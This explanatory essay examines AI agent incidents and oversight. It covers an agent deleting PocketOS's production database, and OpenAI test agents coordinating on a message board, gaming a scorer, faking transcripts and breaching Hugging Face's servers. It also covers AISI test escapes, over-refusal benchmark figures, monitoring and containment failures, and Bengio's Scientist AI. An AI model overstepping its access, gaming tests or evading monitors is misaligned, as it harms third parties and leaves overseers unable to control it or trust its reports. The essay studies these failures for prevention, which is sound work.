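Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also gave the agent permission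 to delete storage. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the volume's backups too.

Nobody could have intervened in those nine seconds unless the command had required human approval. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to pick up cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to reconstruct the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports.

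Crane and Railway disagree about several points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that every one was "effectively root", meaning it gave complete control. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS had a token with the widest scope. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

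They also disagree about the backups. Crane thought Railway kept them only on the volume they were supposed to protect, and quoted its documentation as saying so. Railway says it also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Railway's claim that the data survived. But Crane still had no answer more than 30 hours after the deletion, and a backup does not help customers while they cannot find or use it.

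The agent made a bad decision, but the command it used had already been dangerous when people ran it. Railway's post opens by comparing the incident to a television story about an AI that goes rogue, while its support forum suggests a more ordinary explanation. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a customer describes losing a live database on April 13 after running the same command, `volumeDelete`, on the wrong volume. The customer calls it their own mistake and does not blame an agent. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee confirmed that the command deleted data immediately and permanently. Only people who used the website had 48 hours to undo a deletion.

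Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. He treats this as proof that the agent knew its rules and broke them, but it is weaker evidence than that. The model wrote the text afterwards, when Crane asked it to explain, and a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its action. The rule it quoted was also about destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and did not mention databases. Crane's broader argument is that instructions to a model are only advice and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits, which doesn't depend on the confession.

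An approval step in Cursor might not have prevented the deletion. Crane doesn't report whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command. If it did, the person would have seen a web request with a long identification number for the volume, but nothing to indicate that this was the live database or that the backups would also be deleted. Someone who had been approving web requests all afternoon could easily have approved it. Crane wants the hosting company to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. This would have been more likely to work, because the hosting company knows what the volume contains and can tell the person confirming.

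Such accidents have continued with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. These are individual reports, and nobody has published how often agents destroy data compared with human programmers doing the same work.

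### Permissions that match the task

In computer security, the principle of *least privilege*, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, limits this kind of damage by giving every program and user only the permissions needed for the job at hand. The agent at PocketOS needed to change the staging environment but not the live one, and a domain token did not need permission to delete storage.

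The dispute over Railway's tokens shows why limiting an agent's permissions is harder than it sounds. Permissions can be limited by place, such as one project or one environment, or by operation, such as adding a domain or deleting a volume. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's tokens could cover a whole account or only one workspace, project or environment. A token restricted to staging would probably have stopped the agent. But PocketOS needed its token to manage domains, presumably including those of the live service, and a token limited only by place that covered the live service could still have deleted the live database. Preventing that requires a limit by operation, which Crane asked for.

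An agent can also use the permissions of every password and token it can find. PocketOS had not given the agent the domain token for this task, but had left it in a file the agent could read. Railway now recommends a connection for AI agents that uses short-lived tokens, keeps none of them on the user's disk, and lets the user choose which projects the agent may reach. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the connection's predefined set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

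Owners can also grant permissions in stages. An agent might first be allowed to read a copy of the data, then to propose changes that a person applies, then to make changes in a staging environment, and only later to make small changes to the live system. People can review its work at each stage before allowing more. Railway's website offers a version of the second stage by collecting proposed changes and showing the user the differences before anything takes effect. However, conditions in an early stage have to resemble those in the later one for the results to be a useful guide. Knight installed its code gradually over several days but learned nothing about how the eighth server would treat the new orders.

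All this takes time to set up, and an agent that must stop to ask for a missing permission is less useful. The pressure to remove human steps therefore also encourages firms to use tokens that give access to everything. One alternative is to rely on the agent to recognize when it lacks permission.

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, measured how well agents can tell whether they are authorized to do something. They took harmful tasks and wrote several variants of each, using the same tools and a similar sequence of steps. One variant looks routine but requires something the agent has no permission to do, while another looks risky but is fully authorized. The agent has to find out whether it has permission as it works. They tested 17 combinations of models and agent software on 1,000 sets of these variants.

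| Model | Blocked unauthorized tasks that looked routine | Completed authorized tasks that looked risky |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 66.4% | 90.2% |

The cautious models mostly avoid anything that looks dangerous, even when they have permission. This leaves a lot of useful work undone, and an owner whose agent refuses most legitimate maintenance may respond by loosening its restrictions or choosing a less cautious model. Yang and colleagues added a small model that revises the agent's reasoning before each action. Across ten set-ups, it raised completion of authorized tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and blocking of unauthorized ones by 5.4 points.

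The first column doesn't show that Claude would have left PocketOS's database intact, because the unauthorized tasks come from requests with a harmful purpose, which models have had a lot of training to refuse. At PocketOS, nobody asked for anything harmful. The agent was trying to be helpful and was wrong about what a command would affect. The tests also used simulated systems. Even a block rate of 99.5% lets through five in every thousand, which is too many if one of them can delete a company's records.

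### Actions people can take back

After the incident, Railway changed `volumeDelete`, a command in the API that programs use to control Railway, so that deleted data stays recoverable for 48 hours. Deletions on the website already worked this way. In a soft delete, as programmers call it, the system marks the data as deleted and hides it, then erases it later. If `volumeDelete` had worked this way in April, Crane could have undone the deletion within minutes of noticing it.

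This delay is a better protection than approval in one important respect, because people only have to notice the result in time, not recognize the mistake in advance. A missing database is obvious within minutes, so 48 hours is plenty. It would be much too short to catch an agent that altered one in a thousand customer balances or filled a table with invented people. The agent must also be unable to skip the delay. If the token that deletes a volume can also empty the trash, the delay still protects against accidental deletion, but an agent intent on removing the volume can bypass it.

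Backups need the same separation. A copy on the same volume protects against a bad edit but is lost if the volume is deleted. Restoring also has to work under realistic conditions. When Knight tried to return to an earlier version, it spread the fault from one server to the others. If the team had rehearsed removing the new code while the new orders were still arriving, it would have seen Power Peg start.

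Some actions can't be made reversible. Each of Knight's trades had somebody else on the other side, so Knight could not undo them by restoring yesterday's data. The same goes for an email that people have read or a payment that the recipient has already spent. For such actions, owners have to limit how much the program can do before it stops. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of faulty trading. At that rate, an automatic halt after one minute would have saved roughly $450 million, though the loss may not have built up evenly, because large positions move prices.

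Delay can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. A bank can hold an agent's payments for an hour before sending them, and anyone can cancel them during that hour. A trading firm cannot delay orders that would be worthless an hour later, so it has to rely on limits and automatic halts.

### Clicking through

Owners who cannot make an action reversible or cap its size often require a person to approve it. This is not reliable by itself, because people approve automated suggestions too readily. Drawing on other people's experiments, Kasneci and Kasneci report that users often accept incorrect AI recommendations and that explanations do not dependably fix this. Their article is an argument and does not estimate how often this happens at work. They suggest that trust grows with each satisfactory use, while serious failures are too rare to correct it. They use the term "calibration debt"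 for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 10,000 would destroy important data. The user would see a destructive request once every 50 working days on average. Reading each request properly takes 30 seconds, which adds up to about 83 hours of reading for each destructive request. If the damage would take 400 hours to repair and a careful reader catches half of these requests, the reading saves an average of 200 hours of repair and is worth doing. But a user who sees only harmless requests for weeks will probably stop reading long before a destructive one arrives.

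Now suppose the agent asks only about deletions and other drastic steps, which come up twice a day, including the destructive request. Finding that request takes 50 minutes of reading instead of 83 hours, because one request in 100 is bad instead of one in 10,000. This is a good reason to ask rarely, but it works only if the agent correctly identifies which steps are drastic. A rule that looked for the word "delete" in commands on the user's own computer might have missed a web request to Railway.

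Kasneci and Kasneci also want to make it harder to approve an action without thinking. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend that the person see the evidence and the uncertainty, and write a justification in their own words, before deciding. In the PocketOS case, an employee who had to write why the volume should be deleted would have had to find out what was on it. Employees could tolerate this extra work twice a day, but not 200 times.

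### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law has a provision on this subject. Article 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it is malfunctioning
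- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is its most concrete demand, and it resembles the check by a second technician that Knight lacked. The other requirements leave a great deal to providers. Supervisors who are "aware" of automation bias can still give in to it, and the article sets no standard for how many bad suggestions they have to catch. A stop button is also of little use to staff who don't know when to press it, as Knight's employees didn't for 45 minutes.

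The article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed this when they entered into force on July 27, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The article will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

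Even then, the article would probably not cover programs like the ones at Knight, Replit and PocketOS, because the Act does not list ordinary stock trading or software development as high-risk uses. It does list credit scoring, but it exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank that let such a system freeze customers' accounts might not have to meet these requirements either.

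## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The agents at Replit and PocketOS destroyed data by mistake while doing ordinary work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to pass a test. Nobody had told them to break in, and many of them wrote in their reasoning that doing so was outside their task.

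Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which is based on six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

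### The test and its score

The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must use one named weakness in a piece of software to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Under the instructions, an agent could use only the named weakness and would fail if it took another route.

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or contact one another, but they could install software through a shared internal service. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do.

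Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into through the named weakness, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI later described these as tasks "without a safe exit". An agent given an impossible task could not pass honestly, however long it worked, and some agents had enough computing budget to work for days.

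Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours of contacting one another, some agents found a general way to obtain the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

The agents could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and took it to mean that a second check would examine each transcript and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent the following days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

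### From a request for help to an attack

Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

Much of the agents' work was on three ideas: swapping the target program for one that was easier to break into, altering the transcripts, and interfering with the scoring itself. One agent, which had taken over an earlier agent's notes, sent out hundreds of assignments. By July 13 the agents had made progress on all three ideas, but Wijk and colleagues found no general method that worked.

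The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to make a Hugging Face server disclose private data. About eleven and a half hours later, another agent was running its own commands on the company's systems.

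About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours before it began. The agents ran commands on dozens of servers, collected credentials, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the company's public models or datasets.

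### Who noticed, and when

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use an earlier message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | An alert led OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
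| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week | It cut off the agents' access, and disclosed the breach on July 16 |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its own systems | Staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
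| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that linked its agents to the breach | It informed Hugging Face, and told the public on July 21 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The clearest example is June 27, when monitoring raised an alert and people traced it to its source but let the test continue. They could have halted the agents then, two weeks before the breach, but did not recognize a reason to.

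OpenAI's oversight did not end the attack either. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but do not know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Other agents kept working against OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster on July 19.

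### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack served mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. Learning how the scorer worked was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%.

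OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on a simpler kind of cheating, and calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. The scorer explanation fits the circumstances better, because most of the agents already had their flags and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. OpenAI also says that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going for days after they had the flag.

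The percentages are rough. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they sorted it using copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and had no time to check the sorting in detail. These AI analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, and the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analyst then suggested that the first had made the incident sound too serious, because other agents had approved the change.

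### How well a fixed score explains it

Suppose passing is worth 1 point and failing 0, and an agent with an impossible task estimates that breaking into Hugging Face would raise its chance of passing from zero to 2%. Stopping earns 0, while breaking in earns 0.02 on average. The score doesn't count damage to Hugging Face, so breaking in scores higher however much harm it does and however small its chance of helping. The factory controller disabled its inspection for the same reason.

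Some agents did weigh their chances this way. One had prepared a program to interfere with the scoring of its own task. Shortly before submitting, it reasoned that the program would help only if the agent's flag was wrong. It considered that less than 5% likely and thought the program might have a 20% chance of spoiling the result, so it deleted the program.

Other behavior is hard to explain as each agent maximizing its own score. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the outcome. Some set up programs to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, when the information could no longer help them. Many volunteers thought their own score was already lost, so they gave up little. But at least one still had a very large budget left when it agreed, after other agents had pressed it. Wijk and colleagues also noticed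 no agents that tried to benefit from the shared work without contributing.

A goal such as "get ExploitGym tasks to pass, whoever they belong to" would explain this, but so would a learned habit of helping other agents, and the evidence does not distinguish between them. Many agents also had no clear idea of how the attack would help. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems wrote only that the logs there might contain something new. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the company's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious as it explored what it could do.

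The agents' attitude to people also differs from what Cohen and his co-authors predict for a reward maximizer with a long horizon, which would worry above all about being switched off. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions, but the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks that blocked their next step, but they rarely mentioned hiding from people. Only three to six agents considered warning people, and none did.

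This makes the breach good evidence that agents will acquire access and credentials as instrumental goals while working on a test, but much weaker evidence of any plan to escape human control. Wijk and colleagues caution that their searches could have missed a few more serious cases, and that successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

### Habits from training

Evaluation scores don't train a model, so whatever made these agents persist came from before the evaluation. OpenAI reviewed the internal model's training and found that the training had rewarded similar conduct. One agent was asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running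 on, changed the timestamp and also received a reward.

Over one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often. Serious forms of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also increased. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and believes the improvised message boards grew out of that training.

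This explanation is plausible and fits the cooperation better than a purely selfish pursuit of the score does. But OpenAI arrived at it by searching its own records after the fact, and a trend during one training run does not establish what caused the behavior in July. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that such investigations should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior. The August investigation did not examine this, and Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

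### Instructions and containment

Unclear instructions explain little of what OpenAI's agents did. The agents evidently had some grasp of the limits, but it seldom stopped them. They discussed the rule about the named weakness at length and put great effort into getting around it. One wrote that the user had authorized only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. A few refused to take part. When one agent asked whether to email the owner of a private dataset for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied.

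Messages from other agents did more to weaken those limits. In an example from OpenAI, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and carried on. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that AI systems do not reliably separate instructions from data. Their warning applies here, although the message came from another agent of the same kind rather than an outsider.

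Weak containment mattered too, and the number of agents made it worse. Suppose that each agent had only one chance in 10,000 of finding a way to contact the others. With 20,000 agents, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

After that, the others only need to find the message. So a safeguard that stops a single agent 9,999 times out of 10,000 would probably fail in a test of this size.

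OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it had for its commercial products. In preliminary experiments after the breach, it found that its standard product software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. If that result holds, the behavior depends heavily on the situation, which fits a learned habit better than a goal the model pursues everywhere. Even that reduction would not be enough by itself at this scale. If 10% of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems without the protections, about 20 would still do so after a hundredfold reduction.

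### The British tests of July 2026

A second case gives a rough idea of how often agents do this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran its own cybersecurity test from July 25 to 28 and on the last day noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and did no harm that the institute knows of.

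Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. The split between the models does not show that Mythos 5 is more prone to such behavior, because the split also depends on how many runs each model had.

The figure is also a poor guide to ordinary use. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. Unclear instructions are therefore a more plausible explanation for the British cases than for OpenAI's.

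A single average can also mislead. Almost all the OpenAI agents already active on the message board took part in the attack, but the 700 attackers would be at most 3.5% of the 20,000 or more agents overall, which seems lower than the British rate. The rate in a future case could depend less on the model than on whether its copies can find one another.

### What OpenAI changed and paused

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the internal model. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When it published its findings on August 26, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and some research was slowly resuming under new controls.

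Among other changes, OpenAI is restricting internet connections from its research systems, isolating the computers that run untrusted code, and using its own models to look for gaps. It no longer relies on a single barrier. That makes sense, because after OpenAI rebuilt the shared service that had served as the barrier and resumed testing on July 7, agents were back on the internet within a day.

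OpenAI also changed its monitoring. It already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they did not run on these tests. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, it tuned them with hindsight, so they may do less well against unfamiliar misconduct. They also depend on agents writing down what they are doing. In July the agents were very careful about their recorded actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, which future agents might do.

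The most useful change may be a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The test on June 27 continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas under the new rule it would have stopped unless somebody could show that it was safe to continue. Thirty minutes is short compared with the eleven and a half hours between the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data and the first commands on its systems. The rule will be harder to follow if false alarms are frequent, since each one interrupts expensive work.

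OpenAI is also changing its graders so that more of them will give credit to a model that correctly identifies a broken task, asks for clarification or stops safely. In the earlier calculation, where breaking in was worth 0.02, a reward of 0.3 for reporting an impossible task would make stopping much the better choice. But if the grader accepted every such report, an agent with a 20% chance of solving a hard but possible task would also do better by calling it broken, so OpenAI has to know which tasks are impossible. As Wijk and colleagues point out, this is not always easy to determine, and a task that no model has ever solved may just be very hard.

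### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Yoshua Bengio and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI attribute the breach to a combination of a misaligned goal, sufficient capability, and an environment that let the agents act. Virginia Dignum, a researcher in responsible AI, and others object to calling agents "rogue". They say it is a category error that shifts blame from the developer.

The three-part explanation fits the record well. By OpenAI's count, unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, so at most that share was impossible, yet they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The pressure to pass by any means clearly mattered. Less capable agents would not have found the flaws, and better isolation would have kept the agents apart. But OpenAI was responsible for all three conditions. It trained the model, rewarded some of the habits, set the budgets, built the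 sandbox and restarted the test after the first intrusion. The explanation therefore does not excuse OpenAI, and the word "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

Dignum's objection is strongest on responsibility but less useful for prevention. Knight's Power Peg repeated one action until somebody stopped it, and removing the old code would have solved the problem. OpenAI's agents looked for another route when engineers closed the first, and they passed on what they learned. A developer that treated them as ordinary faulty software would keep fixing individual flaws without changing the model's tendency to search for new ones.

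OpenAI says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". That is accurate, but it does not settle who should be held responsible. Nobody at Knight directed Power Peg to buy billions of dollars of shares either, and Knight still paid to settle the case.

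## Scientist AI: a proposal for a capable system that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, traces the Hugging Face breach partly to a misaligned goal. In February 2025, he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a very capable system with no goals. The system would explain observations and estimate how likely an answer is to be true, and people or a separate program would decide what to do. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero the same year to develop trustworthy AI.

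Scientist AI would be an oracle, a system whose only output is answers to questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote about controlling oracles in 2012, and Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe such work as an attempt to contain an already fully formed superintelligence. They would rather train a system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

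### Theories and probabilities

Scientist AI has two parts. The *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. The *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

Suppose fish are dying downstream of the factory in the earlier example. One theory is that the filter leaks solvent, and another is that hot weather has left too little oxygen in the water. The world model starts by giving the leak a probability of 20% and the heat 80%. A water sample then turns out to contain solvent, which would happen 90% of the time if the filter leaked and 5% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a leak is now

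$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 82\%$$

Someone asks whether the fish will recover if the factory replaces the filter. Recovery has a 95% chance if the leak killed them and a 10% chance if the heat did. The inference machine weights these chances by the probability of each theory, which gives $0.82 \times 0.95 + 0.18 \times 0.10 \approx 80\%$. A system that used only the leading theory would have given 95%.

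As in AIXI, the starting probabilities favor theories with short descriptions. Real questions involve too many theories to list, so a neural network would approximate the calculation, learning partly from examples the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues point out that each consistent question has one answer that follows from the starting probabilities and the data, and that more computing power brings the network closer to it. That answer can still be wrong if the data are misleading or incomplete.

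A language model learns to produce statements like those in its training text, whether or not they are true. If the factory's manager told a newspaper that the filter works, Scientist AI would record only that the manager said so, and would have to infer whether the filter works. The manager may have said it because it is true, or to avoid a fine. Bengio and colleagues would record nearly all text as claims in this way, and reserve plain statements of fact for measurements, proofs and the results of computations. They hope the system can then learn about human lies and ambitions without imitating them.

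### How the design keeps goals out

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system poses the risks that worry them only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and could act only by reporting probabilities.

Scientist AI's training objective would depend only on a fixed set of data. A reinforcement-learning agent earns reward by changing its surroundings, real or simulated, whereas Scientist AI would improve its score only by adjusting its own parameters to fit the data better. Nothing that happened after people read an answer would affect that score.

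The Scientist AI would also have no memory between questions. Each question would go to a fresh copy, so the same question would always get the same answer, and no copy could pass a plan on to the next. A system with a hidden goal might still try to infer its situation from the wording of a question, so users should avoid mentioning the system where they can.

Contradictory questions are a less obvious danger. If someone asks how likely the fish are to recover given that the filter both leaks and doesn't leak, no answer is correct, and any number satisfies the training objective. A system with a hidden goal could then choose its answer to influence the reader. The system should therefore reject such questions, as well as questions with extremely improbable assumptions when a wrong answer could do harm.

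Scientist AI would perform the prediction step in Karnofsky's pseudocode, but not the steps that compare actions and pick the best. The proposal describes the prediction step in much more detail than Karnofsky does. But its restrictions apply only to the predictor, and a wrapper that fed each answer and each new observation into the next question would turn the predictor into an agent. Asking for a plan also brings back some of the danger, because a plan may reach a difficult goal through a loophole in the safety rules.

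### Research, guardrails and safer AI

The first use Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI is scientific research. It would suggest experiments that distinguish between theories, and people would carry them out. In the river example, researchers would learn little from counting the dead fish again, since both theories predict many, but they would learn more from measuring oxygen. Suppose the oxygen level is normal 90% of the time if the filter leaks, and low 90% of the time if the heat is the cause. A normal reading would raise the probability of a leak from 82% to 98%, and a low one would reduce it to 33%. On average, the test would remove about half of the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits.

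A system that looks for informative experiments has something to maximize, so it could favor experiments that tamper with the source of the information. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such experiments and have a second copy of Scientist AI screen the rest for danger. They also note that AI has already advanced science without acting, for example by predicting how proteins fold.

Scientist AI could also serve as a *guardrail*, a check on what another AI system proposes to do. Suppose a bank has told its agent not to harm innocent customers, and the agent proposes to freeze 5,000 accounts overnight. The check has three steps:

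1. The world model lists plausible readings of the rule. "Harm" could mean that a customer loses money for good, or that a customer can't reach their money for more than a day.
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the freeze breaks the rule under at least one of these readings. It finds a 1% chance under the first and a 60% chance under the second, so the risk is at least 60%.
3. The guardrail compares the risk with a threshold that people have set, here 5%, and blocks the freeze.

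Counting every plausible reading makes the guardrail cautious. If it instead averaged the two readings and gave the second a weight of 5%, the risk would be about 4% and the freeze would go ahead. But someone has to decide which readings are plausible. Almost any action harms someone under some definition of harm, so a guardrail that accepts far-fetched readings would block nearly everything.

This kind of check avoids approval fatigue, since software can examine the thousandth request as carefully as the first. But it still needs the relevant facts. At PocketOS, a guardrail could have stopped the deletion only if it had some indication that the volume held live data.

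The third use is to help people find out whether they can build a safe superintelligent agent, and how. An untrustworthy agent doing this research could recommend a design with a hidden flaw that served its own goals. Bengio and colleagues see one possible reason to build a superintelligent agent at all: people may need it for defense if somebody else releases a dangerous one.

### The forecast that causes a bank run

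A published forecast can change the event it predicts. Suppose a bank is in some trouble, and a trusted AI system is about to publish the probability of a bank run, in which depositors all rush to withdraw their money. If the published figure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is 50% or higher, they panic and the chance is 99%.

Both 10% and 99% are accurate forecasts, since each turns out to be the true probability once it is published. They do not score equally well, though. A common measure of accuracy is the squared difference between the forecast $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is $p$, the expected error is

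$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (p-q)^2 + p(1-p)$$

- publishing 10%: $0 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$
- publishing 99%: $0 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$

Normally a forecast doesn't affect $p$, so a predictor can minimize its error only by setting $q$ equal to $p$. Rewarding accuracy therefore usually rewards honesty. Here the forecast also changes $p$, and the term $p(1-p)$ is smallest when the outcome is nearly certain. A predictor rewarded for accuracy measured after its forecast is published would therefore score better by causing the run. More generally, Bengio and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

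This can happen without any reward during training. Suppose developers have two versions of a predictor, one that forecasts 10% in such cases and one that forecasts 99%, and they keep the one with the better record after a year. They will keep the second, whose forecasts cause bank runs. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid developers to choose between saved versions based on how accurate their published answers turned out to be. A company would find this rule hard to follow, because a track record is the natural way to judge a forecaster.

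One solution is to ask for the probability of a run on the assumption that nobody will read the answer, for example because a program deletes it at once. The chance of a run is then 10% whatever the system writes. Forecasting 10% has an expected error of 0.09, and forecasting 99% has an expected error of about 0.88, so a system that minimizes expected error will not forecast 99%. Bengio and colleagues recommend this approach and cite Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's 2017 work on oracles.

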